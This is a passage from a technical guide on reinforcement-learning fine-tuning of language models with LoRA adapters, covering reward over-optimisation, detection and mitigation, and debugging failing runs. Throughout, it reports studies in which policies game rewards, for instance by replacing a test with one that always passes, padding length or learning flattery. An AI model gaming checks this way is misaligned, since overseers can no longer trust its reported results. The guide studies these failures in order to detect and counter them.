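The policy ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. A response of 256 characters scores −236, much worse than the −80 of a 100-character summary, so this was not reward hacking, although the post calls it that. The policy could have hacked the reward with any 20 characters of nonsense, which would score zero, the maximum.

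The policy collapsed. Once every response had the same length, all advantages were zero and the reward could no longer change the policy. Only the KL penalty still affected it, bringing the KL back down to about 0.05 while the output was still nonsense. Anyone watching only the KL could have mistaken this for a recovery.

### Whether low rank protects

Adapters may reduce reward hacking by limiting how far the policy drifts from the reference model. Some experiments suggest they do limit drift, and a policy that stays closer to the reference should produce fewer of the unusual responses that a reward model misjudges. Gao and colleagues offer some support. In their runs with different KL penalties, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference.

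"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because a small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially. Low-rank training may produce such changes, so if an adapter's KL from the initial policy is half that of a fully fine-tuned model, its reward hacking is not necessarily half as severe.

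The opposing argument is that hacks are usually simple behaviours, which take very few parameters to learn. Morris and colleagues raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3-8B by about five points by training a single parameter. They explain such results by the way the training signal accumulates over many samples: the signal from features that go with a high reward adds up, while the signal from irrelevant features cancels out. The same should be true whether the rewarded feature is a sound method or a hack, such as a longer answer or a rewritten test, though they didn't measure hacking.

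An adapter's limited capacity could make crude hacks more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models allowed less KL, relied more on length. The study varied model size, not adapter rank, so the parallel is only suggestive.

Experiments with adapters mostly favour the second argument. Besides the rank-32 runs of Wong and colleagues, *hacktrace* (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on programming problems, with a reward based on visible tests. Seven of ten ordinary GRPO runs ended in hacking. Their programs passed the visible tests on 90 to 100% of held-out problems but passed the full tests on only one problem in 60. Two other runs collapsed, and the remaining run did not hack the tests but solved no problems.

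Fewer studies compare ranks. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found no consistent difference between ranks 8, 16 and 32 in a misbehaviour that reinforcement learning amplified. The most direct evidence that a low rank doesn't prevent over-optimisation is the collapse Gernitis saw under a learned reward, both at rank 1 and in full fine-tuning. However, that reward model was for mathematics, not human preferences.

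Supervised training can instil unwanted behaviour in an adapter with very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used rank-32 LoRA on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, and needed about 1,000 examples to instil reward hacking and about 20 to instil flattery. Harmful behaviour can also spread beyond the topics in the training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models with rank-32 adapters trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also gave harmful answers about relationships and politics.

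A rank-1 adapter should also have room for such habits. Twenty answers of 200 tokens contain perhaps 10,000 bits, and by Schulman's estimate a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 6 million bits. This is an inference from capacity. Supervised examples also can't show how readily reinforcement learning would discover the same behaviour.

The choice of model may matter more than the rank. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Supervised tests suggested that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalize hacking from one problem to another much more readily. Wong and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B hack without any such prompt, so how easy the loophole is to find probably matters too.

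A proper test of whether low rank protects against reward hacking would train adapters of ranks 1, 8 and 64 and a fully fine-tuned model against the same human-preference reward model, each at its own best learning rate. An independent judge would then compare policies that had reached the same measured reward. If low rank does protect, the judge should prefer the low-rank policies.

### A reward adapter on the policy's own base

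Hugging Face has an experimental option that saves memory by putting the policy and reward adapters on one frozen base model, in 4 bits if necessary. No study seems to have compared this setup with a separate reward model, so the risks below are inferences from how it works.

When the policy and reward adapters share a 4-bit base model, the main concern is that both can miss the same mistakes in an answer, because they start from the same features with the same rounding errors. If the base represents a correct answer and a subtly wrong one almost identically, the reward adapter may score them alike, and training then does not favor the correct one. A reward model from another model family would also make mistakes, but probably different ones.

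An advantage of sharing the base model is that it can make room for a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a policy can be optimised further against a larger reward model before quality falls, while the policy's own size hardly affects where quality peaks. On a single graphics card, the alternative to sharing a 7-billion-parameter base may be a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model, which could well be easier to exploit.

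Switching between the policy and reward adapters creates a more mundane risk. If the policy adapter accidentally stays active during scoring, every update to the policy also changes the reward model. Scoring the same 50 saved responses every 100 steps would expose this fault, because the reward adapter is frozen and their scores should not change beyond rounding error.

Hugging Face requires the reward adapter to be trained and used on an identical base model. The adapter may rank responses differently if it was trained on 16-bit weights and is used on 4-bit ones, or if it was trained before the supervised adapter was merged into the base. The safest check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons in the exact configuration the run will use.

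### Checking for hacking

The most useful check is a judge not used in training, preferably from a different model family. At each saved checkpoint, the judge compares the policy's answers with those of the supervised model on a fixed set of prompts, in random order. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be noise. If the measured reward climbs while the win rate falls at several checkpoints in a row, that is strong evidence of over-optimisation.

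Judges can share the reward model's preference for long answers, so length needs its own check. Suppose the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.6 while responses grow from 120 to 220 tokens. If the supervised model's answers to the same prompt score 0.5 points higher for every extra 100 tokens, length could account for most of the gain. Repeating the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length shows whether anything else has improved.

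Reading samples catches reward hacks that nobody thought to measure. The best samples to read are the highest-scoring responses and a few chosen at random. A few lines of code can also count, at every checkpoint, how many responses begin with the same five words or contain the same sentence twice.

With a verifiable reward, tests that the policy can't see or change serve as the equivalent of an outside judge. In the seven hacking runs of *hacktrace*, the gap between visible and full tests was 88 to 98 percentage points. Wong and colleagues similarly measure performance with the loophole closed.

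### Stopping earlier and limiting drift

Early stopping is the best-supported mitigation when the reward is learned, because the curve is very flat before its peak. It requires regular checkpoints and an outside judge to choose among them, but no change to the training code.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It made the true score level off sooner but didn't raise the quality reached at a given KL, and it widened the gap between measured and true reward. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their settings. The penalty is still convenient in an unattended run because it limits drift without anyone having to decide when to stop.

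*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained LoRA policies on learned rewards. It used the rewards of good example answers as a guide, so that the policy was no longer trained to score far above any of the examples.

Even if controlling length stops a policy from gaining reward through longer answers, the policy can still exploit tone or formatting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective, but over-optimisation persisted and may have worsened.

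### Improving the reward model

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and lowers the score when they disagree. A common rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Suppose three models score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The second response has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 1.28, below the first response's 1.92.

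Adapters make reward model ensembles practical because each extra member adds only a small set of matrices to the shared base. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) builds its ensemble this way and encourages the adapters to differ. They must differ because members that all overrate long answers will give similar scores, which makes the uncertainty penalty small. Aouad and colleagues describe ensembles as a way to reduce over-optimisation, not eliminate it.

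Training a reward model longer on the same comparisons doesn't help. Gao and colleagues found that four passes through the data didn't improve the true score over one pass, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that a reward model's test loss can rise after a single pass, and Peng and colleagues also stopped after one.

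Peng and colleagues changed the reward model's loss to keep scores within a similar range on every task. On a public set of human comparisons, accuracy hardly changed (69.4% against 69.3%), but the calibration error fell from 4.70 to 3.48, so the size of a score difference better predicted how likely people were to prefer the higher-scoring response.

A weakness in a reward model may be fixable without retraining. Most reward models compute their score as w·h, where h is the model's internal summary of the response and w is a list of weights. *HARVE* (2026) collects pairs in which the reward model prefers a hacked response to a good one, finds the average direction in which h differs, and adjusts w so that the score is less sensitive to that direction. This takes little compute, but the hack has to be known in advance.

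Refreshing the preference data addresses hacks that nobody anticipated. People compare the policy's latest responses, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons before policy training continues. The new comparisons cover responses that the old reward model was not trained on. Aouad and colleagues found slow √log M growth, but all their comparisons came from the starting policy, so their result is not evidence against refreshing the data. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues measured how much refreshing helps.

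### Countermeasures for verifiable rewards

Closing a loophole in the checker is better than any change to the training. Several 2026 studies tested what to do when the loophole is unknown or hard to close.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to adjust the advantages of suspect responses. In its coding task, the best version of this method cut the hack rate of Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its score on LeetCode problems from 11.5 to 20.1. For Qwen3-8B, the hack rate fell from 75.2% to 16.0%, so about one response in six was still a hack.

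Penalising detected hacks gives mixed results. In *hacktrace*, one penalised run passed the full tests on 38% of problems, while at least two others still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues found that most coding runs still ended in hacking under simple penalties based on a language-model judge or a classifier applied to the policy's activations. Better-designed penalties reduced hacking to its level before training in some of their medical and biography experiments.

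Ward and colleagues used a removable adapter instead of a penalty. They gave Qwen3-8B two adapters and a detector that recognised only one kind of hack. Flagged responses updated only one adapter, and all other responses updated both. After training, they deleted the adapter that had learned from the flagged responses.

In the Countdown-Code testbed, the policy solves a number puzzle and returns both its solution and the code that tests it. With both adapters active, up to 38% of responses replaced the test with one that always passes. Deleting one adapter cut hacking of every kind to nearly zero, and the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. An ordinary penalty eliminated the detected hack, but about 26% of responses then used a different hack. The adapters were extra neurons rather than LoRA matrices, so the result still needs to be replicated with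 LoRA.

Changing the prompt is simpler. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction about the loophole to the training prompt and removes it after training, so that the policy associates hacking with the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle, reports hacking in nearly 100% of responses with the instruction and almost none without it. Ward and colleagues had less success on the same puzzle, where inoculation reduced hacking without eliminating it. The method seems worth trying, but only if the final policy is tested under its normal prompt.

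Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems in training reduced hacking, with or without a detector. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose one of 16 responses hacks the test and the other 15 fail honestly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of the other responses solve the problem honestly, the hack and the honest solutions each get only +0.88. A policy that can already solve some of its training problems therefore learns from honest solutions as well as from hacks.

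## Finding the cause of a failing run

Most diagnostic checks take minutes, while a full control run can take days of GPU time. If one test has a 10% chance of finding the fault in five minutes and another has a 50% chance in 50 hours, the first has about 120 times the chance per hour, so it should come first.

A basic fault also spoils every later experiment. If the adapter never reaches the sampler, for instance, a learning-rate sweep gives a flat reward at every rate, which makes the rate seem not to matter. WalkingLabs' *Appendix A*, a debugging guide, recommends checking the environment and data first, then the evaluation, then the reward, and the algorithm last.

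### Before training

Hugging Face advises starting from a working example and changing one thing at a time. After that, the first check is whether the adapter has any effect. The user copies the adapter, fills the copy's B matrices with small random numbers, and loads it into the trainer, the sampling engine and the evaluation script to compare token probabilities on a few fixed prompts. In all three programs, the probabilities should differ from the base model's by about the same amount.

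The same altered adapter can also test saving and reloading. With random sampling turned off, a new process that loads it should generate the same text with nearly the same log-probabilities. An untouched adapter, with B still at zero, would pass this test even if the file were missing.

Next, it helps to print one training batch as text and mark the tokens that count towards the loss. Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists several bugs that let a run continue while the model learns the wrong thing, including prompt tokens or padding in the loss and a reward attached to the wrong position. The scorer also needs a test, in which it should clearly separate 100 good answers from 100 answers to other questions.

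A short run with a trivial reward then tests the whole loop. For example, the reward could be 1 if the response contains a word that the policy already uses in a fifth of its responses. With groups of eight, about 83% of groups will contain responses with and without the word, so it should become more common within a few dozen updates. If it doesn't, training on the real reward is pointless until the loop is fixed.

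This test misses some bugs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a GRPO implementation with a wrong per-token ratio in its KL correction. The loss still fell, the reward rose and benchmark scores stayed stable. Finding the bug required comparing the code with the formula or auditing the per-token ratios, so it's worth calculating them by hand for one response.

The last thing to check is whether the policy has anything left to learn from the task. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages, using a verifiable reward. They presumably trained all the weights, since the embeddings changed too. On tasks that the supervised model had largely learned, none of 18 runs improved its 49.1% success rate by more than chance could explain. Training with the same code raised success from 20% to 42% on ten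 other tasks, which showed that the code could improve a model.

They had chosen those ten tasks because random sampling succeeded more often than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. They recommend making this comparison before training. Some of the 22-point gain may come from the selection, since greedy decoding's poor results on these tasks came from only a few attempts each. The rule also seems too strict. GRPO can learn from any prompt whose responses earn different rewards, even if greedy decoding does better on average, so counting those prompts is a more direct test.

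### Reading several metrics together

A flat reward has different causes depending on whether the policy is moving, so the reward and the KL need to be read together.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flat, KL flat | Frozen adapter, updates too small, or equal rewards within groups | Compare token probabilities with the adapter on and off, then count the groups with equal rewards |
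| Reward flat, KL rising | Adapter missing from the sampler, or a reward that is mostly noise | Compare the sampler's recorded probabilities with the trainer's |
| Reward rising, judged quality falling | Reward hacking, or an evaluation that differs from training | Have the judge rate responses saved during training |
| Sudden loss of reward after steady gains | Steps too large, collapsed entropy, or a fault in sampling or scoring | Test checkpoints from before and after the drop on the same prompts |

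In the second pattern, the sign of the KL estimate can help identify the cause. If the sampler is stuck on the starting policy, PPO's estimate turns negative and keeps falling, because the text still comes from the reference policy and is on average more likely under that policy than under any other. GRPO's estimate rises instead, which looks like ordinary drift.

In the third pattern, if the judge also dislikes the saved training responses, the cause is probably reward hacking. If the judge likes them, the evaluation is at fault. Verma lists one such fault, using different chat templates in training and evaluation, which makes badly formatted outputs common in evaluation but absent in training.

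If the earlier and later checkpoints score the same, the policy is fine and the problem is in sampling or scoring. If the later one scores worse, the cause probably arose earlier in training. Verma reports that most failing runs show warning signs in entropy, reward spread, KL or gradient norm 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

A run that fails on its first step usually has a wrong setting. Verma gives the example of GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips per response instead of per token and needs a clipping limit of about 0.0003. With GRPO's usual limit of 0.2, the loss becomes undefined and the gradient norm reaches about a million.

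### Runs with tools

Averages can hide a problem that affects only some tokens. Suppose 5% of tokens come after a tool call, and their average KL rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the rest stay at 0.01. The overall average then rises only from 0.010 to 0.012.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) reports this pattern in agents that use tools. It tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio between policies, separately for text-only contexts and contexts after a tool call. The percentile grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. Loss, reward, entropy and overall KL remained stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

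According to Microsoft, tools return text the policy didn't write, which leads to contexts where the reference model gives the policy's tokens very little probability. The ratios become extreme, and because the variance of the gradient depends on their squares, a ratio of 10 contributes 100 times as much as a ratio of 1.

I would treat the explanation with some caution, because the experiments were small and its ratio has the reference policy in the denominator, whereas PPO and GRPO use the policy that generated the batch. Training by mistake on the tool's output, another fault in Verma's catalogue, might also make the tokens after a tool call look unstable, so the loss mask is worth checking first. Still, splitting the metrics takes little compute, and Hugging Face has added Microsoft's diagnostic toolkit to TRL.

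### Where the guides disagree

Published guides agree that nobody should trust the reward alone and that reading samples is essential. They disagree widely about when to intervene.

| Guide | KL that calls for action | Clip fraction that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Above 10 | – |
| Lambert | Above 10, or flat at 0 | 0%, or above 50% |
| von Csefalvay | Above 0.5 (warning) or 1.0 (stop) | Below 1%, or above 30% |
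| Verma | Above 0.5 | – |
| WalkingLabs | Above twice the target | Above 40% |

Much of the disagreement about KL probably comes from different units. Von Csefalvay's sample code applies the same limit of 0.5 to TRL's PPO figure, which is a total over each response, and its GRPO figure, which is an average per token. For 200-token responses, the limit is therefore 200 times stricter under PPO. The code also applies this limit to the KL between consecutive policies.

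A clip fraction of zero is a warning only if the run makes several updates per batch.

Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and calls this a starting point. In Gan and colleagues' web agent, the supervised model's entropy was already about 0.01, so this rule would have stopped a healthy run immediately. It is safer to set the limit relative to the entropy in the run's first few steps.

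Lambert also recommends larger batches as one of the least demanding ways to stabilise training. The poor results with larger batches in *Structure Over Scale* don't necessarily contradict this, because those runs also made fewer updates. But training with a larger batch takes much more compute if the number of updates stays the same.

### Checkpoints and rolling back

WalkingLabs recommends keeping the best, last and failed checkpoints, because the failed one is needed to study what went wrong. A rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 44 million parameters, so each checkpoint takes roughly 440 MB with Adam's statistics. Saving one every 25 updates over a 674-update run takes about 12 GB.

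Adam's statistics are worth saving in each checkpoint despite the space they take. Without them, the first update after a restart moves almost every entry of the adapter by the full learning rate, and the resulting jump can look like the original failure.

The first restart should use unchanged settings. If the failure doesn't recur, the cause may have been chance or an infrastructure fault. If it does recur, the next restart should change only one setting. The last checkpoint before the reward fell may already be damaged, since warning signs can appear 100 steps before the drop. A binary search over 16 checkpoints finds the latest recoverable one in about four short restarts.

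A saved adapter also allows some tests without further training. Setting B to zero in the attention or MLP layers returns those layers to their starting values, and testing the result takes one evaluation. Gan and colleagues did the equivalent with an agent that had degraded at a learning rate of 0.00001, restoring one group of weights at a time. Success on the harder tasks was 11% before the repair. It rose to 37% with the attention weights restored, 40% with the MLP weights, and only 14% with the embeddings. The supervised model had scored 37%. Each figure comes from just 35 attempts.

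### Control runs

Control runs come last because they take a lot of GPU time. The GPU times below are rough estimates based on the rank-8 run in *Structure Over Scale*, which used about 52 H100-hours for 674 updates of an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Control | GPU-hours per 100 updates | What a change in the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate sweep, three rates | 23 | The run was badly tuned |
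| Second rank, same alpha | 8 | The adapter's size matters |
| Unquantised base in trainer and sampler | 8 | The 4-bit weights or the mismatch they caused are to blame |
| Full fine-tuning and an adapter on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | About 4 | If only the adapter fails, the adapter is to blame |
| Second seed | 8 | The failure was partly chance |

A control run has to continue past the point where the original failed. If the original failed at update 300, starting the control from a checkpoint at update 250 saves most of the compute, provided the run wasn't already failing by then. A control that changes the rank has to start from the beginning, because the old adapter's matrices have the wrong shape.

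The learning-rate sweep should usually come first, because a bad rate can cause the same symptoms as most of the other faults. The rule that adapters need ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning is only a guide, and Chen and colleagues found that in one common setup the best rate is the same for both. The rates tested shouldn't be too far apart. In Gan and colleagues' runs, a rate of 0.000003 did no harm, 0.00001 lowered success by 15 points, and 0.00002 reduced it to zero.

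The run at the second rank needs to be longer than people might expect, because early learning curves hardly depend on rank when alpha is fixed. The unquantised control needs more memory, which may mean renting a larger GPU for a few hours.

A full fine-tuning run on a smaller model helps find the cause only when compared with an adapter run on the same model, with a suitable learning rate for each. Thinking Machines Lab puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's, so the two runs together still take less compute than one run of the large model. If both fail, the reward, data or algorithm is more likely to be the cause than the adapter, although the task may be too hard for the small model.

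One extra seed is often too few to show whether a change of settings fixed a failing run. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with four seeds. Plain GRPO ended at 7.7% accuracy on two of them and at 43 to 47% on the other two. If a run fails half the time by chance, one success after a change of settings is almost no evidence that the change helped, and even three successes in a row would happen one time in eight without it. Gan and colleagues tested a setting that seemed to gain about five points, but over six training seeds it averaged 49.7%, practically the same as the supervised model.

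Using the same seeds for both methods in a comparison reduces noise in the measured difference. In *Structure Over Scale*, full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% on three seeds, and DoRA scored 84.0%, 76.6% and 62.5%. Both methods scored lowest on the third seed. The seed-by-seed differences have a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 13 if the runs had varied independently.

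### An invented example

In this illustrative run, an engineer trains an 8-billion-parameter chat model with a rank-16 QLoRA adapter, GRPO and a learned reward. Two engines each generate half of the responses. The average reward climbs from 0.8 to 1.4 in 200 steps, then drops to 1.1 and stays there, while the KL per token jumps from 0.03 to 0.05. The learning rate appears to be too high.

The engineer first tests the checkpoints from steps 200 and 220 on the same 200 prompts. A judge prefers them to the supervised model 62% and 61% of the time, so the policy hasn't become noticeably worse. The reward model then rescores 50 saved responses and gives the same scores as before, which makes a scoring fault unlikely.

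Sampling is the remaining possible cause. Samples from one engine have an average reward of 1.4, while those from the other average 0.8, the same as at the start of training. The second engine's recorded probabilities also differ sharply from the trainer's. Its log shows that it crashed at step 201, restarted without the adapter, and rejected every transfer after that.

The tests take less than an hour. The engineer repairs the transfer, goes back to step 200 because the later updates used stale responses, and resumes with the same settings. The reward returns to 1.4 and keeps rising. If the engineer had lowered the learning rate and restarted everything, both engines would have reloaded the adapter, the reward would have recovered, and the learning rate would have seemed to be the cause.
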